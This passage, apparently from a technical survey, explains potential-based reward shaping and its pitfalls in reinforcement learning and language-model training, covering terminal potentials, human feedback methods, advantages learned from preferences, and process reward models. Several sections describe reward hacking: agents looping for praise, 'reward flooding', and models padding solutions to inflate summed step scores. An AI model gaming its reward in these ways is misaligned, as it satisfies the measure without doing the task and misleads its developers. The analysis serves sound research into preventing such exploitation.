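Training an agent is unnecessary if $V^*$ is already known, but a rough estimate of it can help. In an experiment from the 1999 paper that Klassen describes, an agent crosses a grid where each move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. Ng and colleagues estimated the number of moves left by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8, and used the negative of that number as the potential. The agent learned faster than it did without shaping, even when they halved the potential.

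Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that such a bonus amounts to a head start. Consider two agents that learn a table of Q-values. Agent A receives the bonus. Agent B doesn't, but each of its Q-values starts $\Phi(s)$ higher. After a step, A moves its estimate by a fraction of the error

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q_A(s',a') - Q_A(s,a)$$

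Substituting $Q_B = Q_A + \Phi$ turns this into $r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q_B(s',a') - Q_B(s,a)$, which is B's error. Both agents therefore make the same updates, and their tables always differ by $\Phi(s)$. They also behave identically if their choices depend only on differences between Q-values in the same state, as greedy choices do.

### The discount and the last state

The proof needs the same $\gamma$ in the bonus and in the return. If a developer adds the plain difference $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ while the learner discounts, the bonuses sum to

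$$-\Phi(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi(s_t)$$

and the agent has a reason to linger in states with a high potential. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a potential of 10, it gains about 0.1 for each step that it stands still. The correct form prevents this by charging exactly that amount, since $0.99 \times 10 - 10 = -0.1$.

Terminal states must also have a potential of zero, as Marek Grześ showed in 2017. Otherwise $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ stays in the return and rewards the agent for where it finishes. Suppose cell 2 of the corridor has a side door that ends the episode with a reward of −1, and an evaluator gives the space behind the door a score of 12. If the other potentials are $V^*$, leaving by the side door has a shaped reward of −1 + 12 − 9 = 2, compared with 0 for reaching the goal. With a potential of zero behind the door, the shaped reward for leaving is −10. A learned evaluator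 won't necessarily output zero for a finished episode, so the training program has to replace its score there with zero.

This condition is easy to overlook in a small test. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) describe a system in which a language model divides a task into subgoals and scores the agent's progress on the current one. The potential is that score times a constant. They prove invariance for endless episodes and check it in an environment with three states, where two steps forward end the episode and earn a reward of 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best true return is 0.9. For a potential of 1 in every state, they report a best shaped return of 0.71, which is 0.9 − 1 + 0.81. The 0.81 is the terminal state's discounted potential, which should have been zero.

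The best policy stayed the same for all four potentials that Hounwanou and colleagues tried. It would have changed with a potential of −20 in the terminal state and 0 elsewhere. Finishing would score 0.9 − 16.2 = −15.3, while staying put forever, at −0.1 per step, would score −1.

### Potentials that change during training

Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the theorem in 2012 to potentials that change while the agent learns. If $\Phi_t$ is the potential at step $t$, the bonus becomes

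$$\gamma\Phi_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - \Phi_t(s_t)$$

The sum still reduces to $-\Phi_0(s_0)$ if terminal potentials are zero, because each state has the same potential when the agent enters it and when it leaves. If the program instead uses the old potential for both states of a step, each update leaves a remainder proportional to $\Phi_t(s_{t+1}) - \Phi_{t+1}(s_{t+1})$. An agent that can influence the updates may learn to collect these remainders.

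Hounwanou and colleagues' system has this fault because it scores both states of a step against the old subgoal. When the agent completes a subgoal, its score on that subgoal is high and its score on the next one is usually low, so the agent keeps the difference as a bonus for completion. This bonus may be sensible, but the theorem doesn't cover it. The language model also rewrites the plan at intervals, which might let the agent earn the bonus repeatedly for similar subgoals.

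Two papers seem to disagree on whether a changing potential keeps the guarantee. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) state that it does, based on the 2012 result. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes together with the policy, and they recommend freezing it. They propose a potential that estimates how much text a language model still has to write, but do not test it in reinforcement learning.

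The two statements are about different procedures. Müller and Kudenko retrain their potential at intervals and then recompute all the stored rewards with the new one. After each update, the agent faces a problem with a single fixed potential, and all these problems have the same optimal policies. The shaped Q-values equal $Q - \Phi$, so they shift with every update and the learner's estimates are out of date for a while. Keeping the optimal policies the same therefore doesn't guarantee that the learner will find one, and learning is easier if the potential stabilizes.

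The length estimate, by contrast, depends on the policy. If a developer judged each policy with a potential computed from that policy, the term $-\Phi(s_0)$ would vary between policies. In the extreme case $\Phi = V_\pi$, every policy has a shaped return of $V_\pi(s_0) - V_\pi(s_0) = 0$, however good or bad it is. Keeping the potential fixed while comparing policies or computing a gradient avoids this problem. Accordingly, the formula of Zhang, Yang and colleagues blocks gradients through the potential. The potential may change between comparisons, but all the policies in one comparison need the same one.

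### Planners with a short horizon

A planner that looks $h$ steps ahead adds up only the first $h$ bonuses. The potentials in the middle cancel as before, and the planner maximizes

$$\sum_{t=0}^{h-1}\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^h\Phi(s_h) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Apart from the constant $\Phi(s_0)$, this is the formula for lookahead with a value estimate, with $\Phi$ in place of $\hat V$. Invariance is therefore guaranteed only when optimizing over the whole episode. When optimizing over $h$ steps, errors in the potential do the same harm as errors in a value estimate, and the same bound on the loss from lookahead applies.

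With $h = 1$, an error in the potential can decide the action. Suppose an evaluator correctly gives cell 1 of the corridor a score of 8 but gives cell 2 a score of 3 instead of 9. The shaped reward for going forward from cell 1 is −1 + 3 − 8 = −6, and the shaped reward for idling is −1, so a myopic agent idles forever. An agent that looks two steps ahead gets −6 + 6 = 0 for going forward twice and at most −2 for any plan that begins with idling. It goes to the goal because the error in cell 2 cancels when the plan passes through that cell.

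A developer could protect the myopic agent by computing the bonus with the agent's own discount factor, which is zero. The bonus would then be $-\Phi(s)$ for every action, so it would not affect the agent's choice. Myopic training on an overseer's approval instead uses the lack of neutrality deliberately, because the score is supposed to determine the action.

### Shortening the horizon on purpose

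In 2021, Ching-An Cheng, Andrey Kolobov and Adith Swaminathan proposed heuristic-guided reinforcement learning, which gives up invariance in return for an easier problem. The developer supplies a guess $\Phi$ at the optimal value and a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The agent then learns with the reward and discount

$$\tilde r = r + (1-\lambda)\gamma\Phi(s'), \qquad \tilde\gamma = \lambda\gamma$$

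At $\lambda = 1$ this is the original problem, and at $\lambda = 0$ the agent looks one step ahead and relies on the guess for the rest. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, the new discount is 0.891, so the rough horizon falls from 100 steps to about 9. The method is equivalent to adding the potential-based bonus and then discounting by $\lambda\gamma$ instead of $\gamma$, because in that case

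$$\sum_t(\lambda\gamma)^t\big(r_t + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0) + \sum_t(\lambda\gamma)^t\big(r_t + (1-\lambda)\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})\big)$$

If $\Phi = V^*$, shortening the horizon introduces no bias, since $(1-\lambda)V^* + \lambda V^* = V^*$ and the optimal values stay the same. Otherwise the best policy for the new problem may be suboptimal for the old one. That policy acts greedily on a blend of $\Phi$ and the new problem's own optimal values. If $\Phi$ is off by at most $\epsilon$, the blend is off by at most $(1-\lambda)\epsilon/(1-\lambda\gamma)$, and the bound for one step of lookahead gives a loss of at most

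$$\frac{2\gamma(1-\lambda)\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-\lambda\gamma)}$$

For $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the bound is 38 at $\lambda = 0$, 26 at $\lambda = 0.9$ and 6.4 at $\lambda = 0.99$. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 20, so the bound is informative only when $\lambda$ is close to 1 or the guess is good. Cheng and colleagues raise $\lambda$ towards 1 during training, which removes the bias by the end. They also recommend cautious guesses, because an agent seeks out states whose guessed value is too high.

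### Language models and vision-language models as potentials

Recent work uses general-purpose models to evaluate progress, and invariance is attractive because these models make mistakes. Müller and Kudenko trained simulated robot arms with help from small vision-language models. The model receives two images and a sentence describing the goal, and it chooses the image that shows more progress. A Bradley–Terry model learns a score for each image from these choices. The potential is 0.9 times the logistic function of the score, and it is zero at the end of the episode. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, so keeping the potential below 0.9 ensures that the step that reaches the goal still has a positive reward. The theorem doesn't require this limit, but early in training the limit gives the agent a clearer incentive to reach the goal.

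The models' labels were correct between 55% and 75% of the time on five of the seven tasks, but only 48% and 49% of the time on opening a drawer and opening a door, about the same as always choosing the first image. The potential still sped up learning on all seven tasks compared with the original reward alone, though only slightly on those two. An earlier method that added the same kind of score directly to the reward interfered with learning on three of the five tasks with better labels, and some of its agents settled on suboptimal policies.

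Müller and Kudenko also replaced the vision-language model with a program whose accuracy they could set, and trained 20 agents at each setting on the door task. Even when all the labels were wrong, the agents learned to obtain the true reward, which fits the theorem. More surprisingly, after a slow start, they ended up outperforming the agents trained without shaping. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the bonus may improve exploration even when it points away from the goal. If so, part of the gain on the other tasks may have little to do with the accuracy of the vision-language models' labels.

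*World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies a language model's estimates of progress to longer tasks. The agents are also language models, and they do simulated household chores in ALFWorld and simulated school science experiments in ScienceWorld. For each task, the method first makes a list of milestones from the task description and one successful expert run. A frozen model, Qwen3-VL-32B, then matches the agent's situation to a point on the list, which gives a score from 0 for no progress to 1 for completion. It found the right milestone in 87% of test cases in ALFWorld and 70% in ScienceWorld. The baseline was GRPO, which compares the rewards of several attempts at the same task, with rewards based only on success or failure. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

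| Agent | ALFWorld, outcome only | ALFWorld, with potential | ScienceWorld, outcome only | ScienceWorld, with potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9 | 60.5 | 51.6 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.7 | 72.1 | 66.4 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.4 | 53.6 | 43.0 | 46.1 |

The bonus has the potential form, but the learner discounts it by $\gamma\rho$ instead of $\gamma$. This is the construction used in heuristic-guided learning, with $\rho$ in place of $\lambda$. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it is not policy-invariant. Even with $\rho = 1$, the return would include the last state's potential, so an agent that failed after reaching most milestones would keep some credit. The gains are consistent, but they can't be attributed to the progress scores alone, because the new method also gives each step its own credit, while the baseline gives every step of an attempt the same credit. The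 milestones also contain information from an expert run that the baseline never received.

Language models can also write bonuses that are not potentials. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write reward functions for small grid worlds. In one, the agent has to find a key and open a door. Its success rate was 2.3% without shaping and 97.6% after the model revised its reward function using diagnostics from short training runs. In another, the agent has to avoid lava. The model's first attempts lowered the success rate from 64% to 38%, and revision raised it to only 54%, although results varied widely between runs. A recurring fault was "reward flooding", in which the agent accumulates bonuses without completing the task. A one-time bonus for a milestone avoids the accumulation but, as Wang and colleagues note, can still change which of two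 routes the agent prefers.

### Bonuses for finished answers

When language models learn from a single score for each finished answer, the terminal condition becomes decisive. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, trained an evaluator on pairs of correct solutions to score how sound and economical the reasoning is. In later training, a solution earns

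$$r = r_v\,(1 - \alpha + \alpha q)$$

where $r_v$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, $q$ is the evaluator's score on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. They claim that this preserves the optimal policies of training on $r_v$ alone, because the bonus is potential-based, with the score of the unfinished solution as the potential. In their proof, the prompt has a potential of zero and the sum over all tokens reduces to $\gamma^T$ times the score of the finished solution.

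The terminal condition rules out this remaining term. If finished solutions had a potential of zero, the total bonus would be zero too. Because they don't, the bonus changes which policies are optimal. If two correct solutions have scores of 0.9 and 0.1, $r_v$ alone gives both a reward of 1, while the new rewards are 0.98 and 0.82, so a policy that writes the second solution is no longer optimal. The proposed potential also includes $r_v$, which depends on how the solution will end and is therefore not a function of the text so far.

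A weaker guarantee does hold. Every correct solution earns at least 0.8 and every wrong one earns 0, so a model that could solve every problem would still do so. A less capable model may give up some accuracy for a better score. A method that is right 90% of the time with $q = 0.1$ earns 0.738 on average, while one that is right 80% of the time with $q = 0.9$ earns 0.784. The policy with the highest average reward must still be at least 0.8 times as accurate as the most accurate policy. The bonus changes the objective, but it seems useful. In the experiments, accuracy was 2.0 to 3.9 percentage points higher than with training on correctness alone, across three models and two groups of benchmarks.

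*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) makes a similar claim for a learned bonus added to a reward model's score. The proof reduces the bonus to the potentials of the first and last states and concludes that the policy cannot affect it. But the last state is the finished answer, which the policy writes, so the policy can affect the bonus. Without the terminal condition, any bonus for finished answers can be written in potential form when $\gamma = 1$, even a bonus for the worst answer. Each finished answer's potential is set to its bonus, and all other potentials are set to zero.

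A bonus that met the condition would be the same for every answer to a prompt. Both papers train with GRPO, which subtracts the average reward for a prompt's answers from each answer's reward, so such a bonus would cancel out. Chu reports a win rate of 90.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, compared with 84.3% for GRPO without the bonus. If the bonus caused any of that gain, it did so by differing between answers to the same prompt, and the theorem doesn't cover such a bonus.

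### Learning speed and unfinished training

Shaping with a potential leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can change how soon an agent finds it. In the corridor example, a learner could be given potentials of 8 for cell 1 and 3 for cell 2. By Wiewiora's equivalence, it behaves as if its Q-values started at those potentials. This learner replaces its old estimate completely at each update, always picks the action with the highest Q-value and goes forward if there is a tie. In the first episode it goes straight to the goal, but going forward from cell 1 then has a Q-value of −1 + 3 = 2, while idling there still has a Q-value of 8. In the second episode it idles six times before the two values are equal. It would idle once without shaping, and not at all with the correct potentials.

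A larger error delays learning longer. If the potential of cell 1 is 1,008, the learner idles 1,006 times in the second episode before it goes forward. Stopping training after 500 steps would leave an agent that only idles, even though the optimal policy is unchanged. The theorem implies that an agent close to the best shaped return is equally close to the best true return, but developers seldom know how close a trained agent is.

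The potential also influences which states an agent tries while it learns. If an evaluator overrates a position where a robot can damage itself, the robot may keep returning there until the true reward has corrected its estimates, and the theorem does not limit the damage in the meantime. Shaping also does not correct errors in the original reward. If that reward comes from a second evaluator that overrates some trick, a policy that is optimal because it uses the trick remains optimal whichever potential the developer adds.

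## Judgements of decisions added up as reward

With $V^*$ as the potential, each shaped reward in the corridor equals the step's optimal advantage, which already takes the rest of the episode into account. People who praise or scold an agent while it acts seem to give a similar signal. A dog owner who says "good dog" usually means that the dog did the right thing. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm instead treats the praise as reward and maximizes its sum over time.

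### Rewarding an agent by hand

In TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a person watches an agent and rewards or punishes what it has just done. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) had the agent fit a model $\hat H(s,a)$ to this feedback and take the action with the highest predicted feedback, without adding up predictions for later steps. They reasoned that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects, so the feedback is a direct label for the action. The model only has to rank the actions in each state correctly. The agent often doesn't need random exploration, because the trainer can punish an unwanted action until the model predicts higher feedback for another one.

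TAMER in effect uses a discount factor ($\gamma$) of 0. Knox and Stone asked what happens with higher values in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012). They noticed that earlier systems trained by human feedback had all discounted heavily, mostly with $\gamma$ between 0.7 and 0.9, a pattern nobody had pointed out. One system used 0.99, but it took a step every 5 milliseconds, so feedback a second away counted for only 13% as much as immediate feedback.

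Their explanation starts from a bias towards praise. Of 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or to drive a car up a hill, 45 gave more reward than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. With so much praise, some loop of actions probably earns more reward than punishment. The agent can repeat that loop forever, whereas reaching the goal ends the episode and stops the praise. Without a discount, the loop has an infinite return, which exceeds any reward for reaching the goal. Even with $\gamma = 0.99$, a loop that averages 0.5 per step is worth about 50.

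To test this, Knox and Stone took models of the feedback from the 19 people who had trained the car, and ran a reinforcement learning algorithm on each model's summed predictions. Episodes stopped after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top. With $\gamma = 1$, all 19 models led to the worst possible result, and with $\gamma = 0.99$, 18 did. The algorithm was working, since for every model it collected more predicted feedback per episode with $\gamma = 1$ than with $\gamma = 0$. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents trained with $\gamma = 1$, and all five drove in loops.

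The 19 people had trained an agent that used $\gamma = 0$, and they might have given different feedback to an agent that planned ahead. So in a second experiment, 42 people each trained an agent in a maze, and the agent used one of five discount factors from the start. The higher the discount factor, the fewer agents learned to reach the goal reliably. The difference between $\gamma = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$ was highly significant ($p = 0.0006$), but the difference between $\gamma = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.7$ was not. Some trainers seem to have adapted by punishing more, and one complained that only the punishment key worked. Even so, 35 of the 42 feedback models contained a loop with a positive total, including half of the models from people who had punished more than they rewarded.

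Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, found such loops in a simpler task. They asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house and stay out of the garden. Each person saw 24 single steps, each by a different dog, and responded on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to treats (+1). For 36 of them, the responses to the steps of a six-step loop up the path and back through the garden added up to a positive number, and the average total was 1.20. Another 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days. They praised correct steps less as the dog improved, but 24 of them still gave it a positive total when it walked the loop on the last day.

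In a fuller analysis of the first experiment, Ho, Cushman and colleagues found that 16 of the 39 people graded the tile that the dog stepped on rather than its decision (*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, 2019). They rewarded the dog for staying on the path even when it walked away from the house. With such a trainer, picking the action with the highest feedback may not lead to the house either, because both directions along the path earn praise.

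A developer can also change the task so that reaching the goal no longer stops the feedback. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, let the task continue after the agent reached the goal. Reaching the goal is then part of a longer loop, which can compete with the others. This made them the first to successfully train agents with high discount factors from human feedback alone. Such an agent plans ahead, so it can learn what the goal is and may find a new route if something blocks the one it was taught. The method worked well when the algorithm updated its values for all states equally, but the bias towards praise caused problems again when it mostly updated states near the agent.

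### Feedback that depends on the learner

Could the dog trainers' feedback have been an exact advantage? If outcomes are predictable and there is no discount, the advantage for any policy $\pi$ is

$$A_\pi(s,a) = r + V_\pi(s') - V_\pi(s)$$

When the dog walks in a loop, the values cancel and the advantages add up to the loop's true reward. The dog ends up no closer to the house, so unless the walk itself earns reward, judgements that total 1.20 can't be exact advantages for a single policy. Either the trainers added some praise to every step, or they judged different steps against different policies.

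MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found evidence that the comparison changes. They told people that a virtual dog was already bad, alright or good at walking to a goal without crossing green squares, then showed it behaving that way for two episodes. In the third episode, every dog took the same acceptable but roundabout route. On a scale from −50 to 50, people gave the first step of that route an average of 9.8 if they had seen the bad dog, −18.3 if they had seen the alright dog and −10.8 if they had seen the good dog.

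The optimal advantage of that step is the same in all three cases, so the trainers were not reporting it. The advantage relative to the dog's current policy fits their feedback better, but not perfectly. It should be about zero for a dog that takes its usual route, but the people who had seen the alright dog gave clearly negative feedback.

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) is the learning algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this reading. If $f_t$ is the feedback on action $a_t$, the algorithm changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ by

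$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Praise makes the action more likely, and criticism makes it less likely. If the feedback equals the advantage under the current policy on average, the policy climbs towards a local optimum of the expected return. Praise that fades as the agent improves does no harm, because zero feedback leaves the policy as it is.

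Fading praise can make TAMER abandon a correct behaviour, because it treats each piece of feedback as a new measurement of a fixed quantity. MacGlashan and colleagues used many rapid rewards to train a robot to stay still when it saw a ball, and then to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both were present, it correctly stayed still. They gave it a single reward, which was weaker than the earlier burst, so the predicted feedback for staying fell below that for moving, and the robot drove off. COACH learned all five behaviours they tried on the robot, each in under two minutes, and TAMER learned three. The trainer was one of the researchers and used strategies that suit COACH, so this is more a demonstration than a fair comparison.

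When an algorithm credits an action with the sum of all such feedback that follows, the later feedback adds noise but no bias if it always matches the current policy exactly. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, using the fact that a policy's own advantages average zero.

Adding a constant amount of praise to every step breaks this result. For the agent that tosses a coin in each cell of the corridor, going forward has an advantage of 1 and idling −1. This agent needs four more steps on average to finish from cell 1 and two from cell 2. If the trainer adds $c$ to every step, the total feedback from the current step onwards is therefore $1 + 3c$ on average when the agent goes forward from cell 1, and $-1 + 5c$ when it idles there. If $c$ is above 1, an algorithm that sums the feedback pushes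 the agent towards idling. An algorithm that credits each action only with its own feedback still favours going forward by 2, whatever $c$ is.

Shah and colleagues also prove that summing works for a trainer who gives 1 for each correct action and 0 for any other. Their proof assumes that an agent which follows the trainer's policy receives 1 at every step forever, but in a task that ends at the goal, the rewards stop there. If the corridor also had a step back from cell 2 to cell 1, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ walking straight to the goal would earn $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$, while going back and forth between the two cells forever would earn $1 + 0.81 + 0.81^2 + \cdots$, or about 5.3.

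### The exact advantage as reward

Developers can make the same mistake with preferences between recorded segments. If people choose by regret, a developer may treat the fitted advantage as a reward and train a policy to maximize its sum. Knox and colleagues analyzed the effects of doing this.

If the function is exactly right, very little goes wrong. In every state the best action has an advantage of 0 and the others are below 0. No series of actions can therefore total more than 0, and an agent that always takes the best action gets exactly 0. Every state has an optimal value of 0 under these scores, so the Q-value of an action is

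$$A^*(s,a) + \gamma \cdot 0 = A^*(s,a)$$

The agent that sums the scores prefers the same action as one that picks the highest score. The shaping theorem gives this result for the task's own discount factor, while here it holds for any discount factor. Training a policy on the sum only wastes effort, since the scores already show which action is best.

The argument has an exception in tasks with neither a discount nor a penalty per step. In Murphy's column of three cells, where only stepping off the bottom earns a reward, going up from the middle has an advantage of 0 because the agent can still come back down. An agent that goes up and down forever takes only actions with an advantage of 0, yet it never earns the reward.

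### A constant that comparisons leave open

One kind of error in a learned advantage can't be detected from the data, because comparisons between equally long segments leave a constant undetermined, as they do for learned rewards.

In the corridor, going forward has an optimal advantage of 0 and idling has one of −1. Adding 2 to both gives scores of 2 and 1. An agent that picks the action with the highest score still goes forward, but one that maximizes the sum of the scores gets 4 for walking straight to the goal and $4 + k$ if it idles $k$ times on the way, so it does best by never arriving. Discounting doesn't help much, because idling forever in cell 2 is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, which exceeds the 2 for finishing whenever $\gamma$ is above one half.

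A constant in the other direction makes an agent stop when it should continue. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 per step for patrolling and can switch itself off for a reward of 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$, patrolling forever is worth 100, so patrolling has an advantage of 0 and switching off has an advantage of −100. If the learned scores are all 2 too low, patrolling forever totals −200 and switching off immediately totals −102, so the robot switches itself off.

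Knox and colleagues proposed that whether an agent that sums scores finishes depends on the largest total it can collect around any loop. If that total is positive, the agent never finishes, and if it is negative, the agent always does. Whether this helps or hurts depends on what the best policy does. The table shows which method should do at least as well as the other.

| Largest loop total in the learned scores | The best policy finishes | The best policy never finishes |
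|---|---|---|
| Positive | Picking the highest score | Summing |
| Negative | Summing | Picking the highest score |

The preprint's table has the two methods the other way round, apparently by mistake, since only this order fits the argument in its text.

They tested the hypothesis in 90 gridworlds, each one or two cells wide and three or five cells high. In 60 of them the best policy eventually ends the episode, and in 30 it continues forever. A program generated the preferences from the regret model, so the experiment shows what follows if people judge by regret, not whether they do. Each gridworld was run with 10, 100 or 1,000 preferences, segments of one or two steps, and choices with or without random errors, for a total of 1,080 runs. The two methods performed equally well in 1,005 runs. Of the other 75, 73 differed in the direction the hypothesis predicts, and in the remaining two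 both methods were close to optimal.

The hypothesis explains the failures well but is hard to use for predicting them. Knox and colleagues have not worked out what makes the largest loop total positive or negative in a given case, and they warn developers not to rely on its sign.

### Fixing the constant

One repair is to subtract the highest score in each state from all the scores there, so that the maximum is 0 again. With this change, the two methods did equally well in all 90 gridworlds. Knox and colleagues still advise against the subtraction, because if people had in fact judged by partial return, the scores would be rewards and subtracting could change which policy is best.

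They prefer to include steps after the end of an episode, in which the agent stays in the finished state and scores 0. With these steps included, the data can contradict a wrong constant added to the other scores. In one segment from the corridor, for example, the agent goes forward from cell 1 and then from cell 2. In another, it goes forward from cell 2 and then spends a step in the finished state. Neither contains a bad decision, so people who judge by regret should split evenly. But with 2 added to every score except the fixed 0, the segments total 4 and 2, and the model predicts that 88% of people will choose the first.

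In 30 larger gridworlds, including these steps moved the highest score in each state closer to 0, but not to 0. Agents that summed the scores did poorly without the steps, and Knox and colleagues describe the possible results as "catastrophically poor". The steps made little difference to agents that picked the highest score. Several earlier papers had acknowledged that preferences leave a constant undetermined. Knox and colleagues suggest that researchers often give every episode the same length partly because summing works poorly when lengths vary and these steps are missing.

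Summing can also speed up learning. In 100 gridworlds, Q-learning, which learns Q-values by trial and error, learned faster from an advantage fitted to 100,000 preferences than from the true reward, and fastest from the exact advantage. The speed-up is the head start that a good potential gives. The comparison somewhat favours the learned advantage, because Knox and colleagues tuned the learning algorithm on cases where training on such scores was known to work. An agent that picks the action with the highest score does not need this training.

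### Chatbots and conversations of many turns

Knox and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the early chat models, whose training treated each reply as a separate problem. If the score is a reward, this is short-sighted, because a reply can affect later turns. If the score is an optimal advantage, the same training program isn't short-sighted, because the discount factor doesn't matter and the reply with the highest score is the best one for the whole conversation.

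This would explain why the method worked so well, but it also makes it risky to train a model to plan over a conversation by adding up the same evaluator's scores for each turn. The scores for each prompt can contain a different constant, so they are even less determined than in the gridworlds. Suppose that at every turn a reply that solves the user's problem scores 3 and ends the conversation, while an unnecessary question scores 2. Training on single replies favours the solution. Training on the sum favours asking the question first, for a total of 5, and favours asking ten questions even more. If all the scores were 3 lower, the comparisons between replies would be the same, but training on the sum would favour solving the problem immediately.

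The repairs from the gridworlds are hard to apply here. Subtracting the highest score for each prompt requires finding the best of an enormous number of possible replies. Adding steps after the end of a conversation would require people to compare short, finished conversations with longer ones. Knox and colleagues suggest using the regret model to learn an actual reward, which could be summed safely and might still be useful when users' behaviour changes. But the learning program would need to estimate the optimal advantage for every reward function it tries, and they regard this as an open problem for language models.

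Their reading of chatbot training is plausible, but they offer no data from the people who compared the replies. Comparisons between replies to one prompt can't distinguish $Q^*$ from $A^*$, but picking the highest-scoring reply is right for either. If people consider only the reply in front of them, however, the scores are rewards, and training on single replies is short-sighted.

Adding steps after the end also depends on people judging by regret. If they choose by bootstrapped return, as Marklund and Van Roy propose, the fitted function is $Q^*$. Fixing the score of the finished state at 0 then removes the unknown constant, but idling in cell 2 still scores 8 each time. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* raises a different difficulty. If people judge a segment by $Q^\pi - V^*$, where $\pi$ is the policy that produced it, even the best action can score below 0 wherever that policy later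 acts badly. An agent whose reward is the sum of these scores has a reason to avoid those states or to finish early.

*Contrastive Preference Learning* avoids the sum by putting the policy's log-probabilities in place of the advantage. This also fixes the constant, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so their logarithms can't all rise by the same amount. A developer who wants to sum scores over many turns could instead try to collect judgements of immediate results. In the small experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the wording of the question moved people's choices in that direction. But if people still compared only replies to the same prompt, each prompt would keep its own unknown constant.

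## Process scores as rewards in language model training

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and a program that uses the scores has to combine them. For reranking, developers usually score a solution by its worst step, since one mistake can make the answer wrong. Standard reinforcement learning adds the scores up instead. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Summation* that one evaluator could rank solutions well and still ruin a model trained on its summed scores.

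Cheng and colleagues used an evaluator trained on PRM800K, a dataset in which people judged individual steps of maths solutions. When the evaluator chose among 1,024 solutions to each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy was 62.6%, compared with 42.4% for a single solution and 57.4% for a majority vote. They then used the evaluator to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small maths model. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average on five maths benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% to about 30%.

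When the reward is the sum of step scores and good steps score above zero, a model can raise its reward by writing more of them. If each step scores 0.9, four correct steps that solve a problem total 3.6, while eight sensible remarks about how to approach it total 7.2 without solving it. A learned advantage with a positive constant added to every step has the same problem.

### One solution under both rules

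Cheng and colleagues replace the sum with a minimum. If $r_1, \ldots, r_n$ are the step scores and $w$ is the worst step, the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t,\ldots,r_n) & t \le w\\ 0 & t > w\end{cases}$$

Steps before the worst one share the blame for leading to it, and later steps get nothing. To avoid rewriting the training code, which adds up rewards, they change the rewards instead:

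$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

The fraction is a softmax weight that is largest for the lowest score. As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, the lowest-scoring step gets all the weight, and the new rewards sum to $G_t$.

One of their examples is a flawed solution to a problem about rotating a complex number. The first three steps are thinking, and the other six are the attempted solution. The last column uses $T = 0.1$, the setting from their main experiments.

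| Step | Score | Summed return | Minimum return | Softmax version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 | −0.58 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 | −0.58 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 | −0.01 |
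| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 | −0.01 |

Before any baseline is subtracted, the summed returns make the thinking steps more likely and all six solution steps less likely, even step 4, which scored 0.90. The model could also raise its total from 2.54 to 2.71 by stopping after step 3. Using the minimum instead of the sum makes every step up to the worst one less likely.

Rewarding the minimum step score can also be exploited, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. Stopping after step 3, for example, would raise it from −0.70 to 0.75. This rule removes the reward for padding, but it favours saying very little if the evaluator gives empty answers a good score.

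Summing the scores would be less dangerous if they could never be positive. If each score is the probability that a labeller would accept the step, a program could add the logarithms of the scores, which is equivalent to multiplying the scores. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so padding a solution with extra steps cannot raise the sum.

### Three kinds of exploitation

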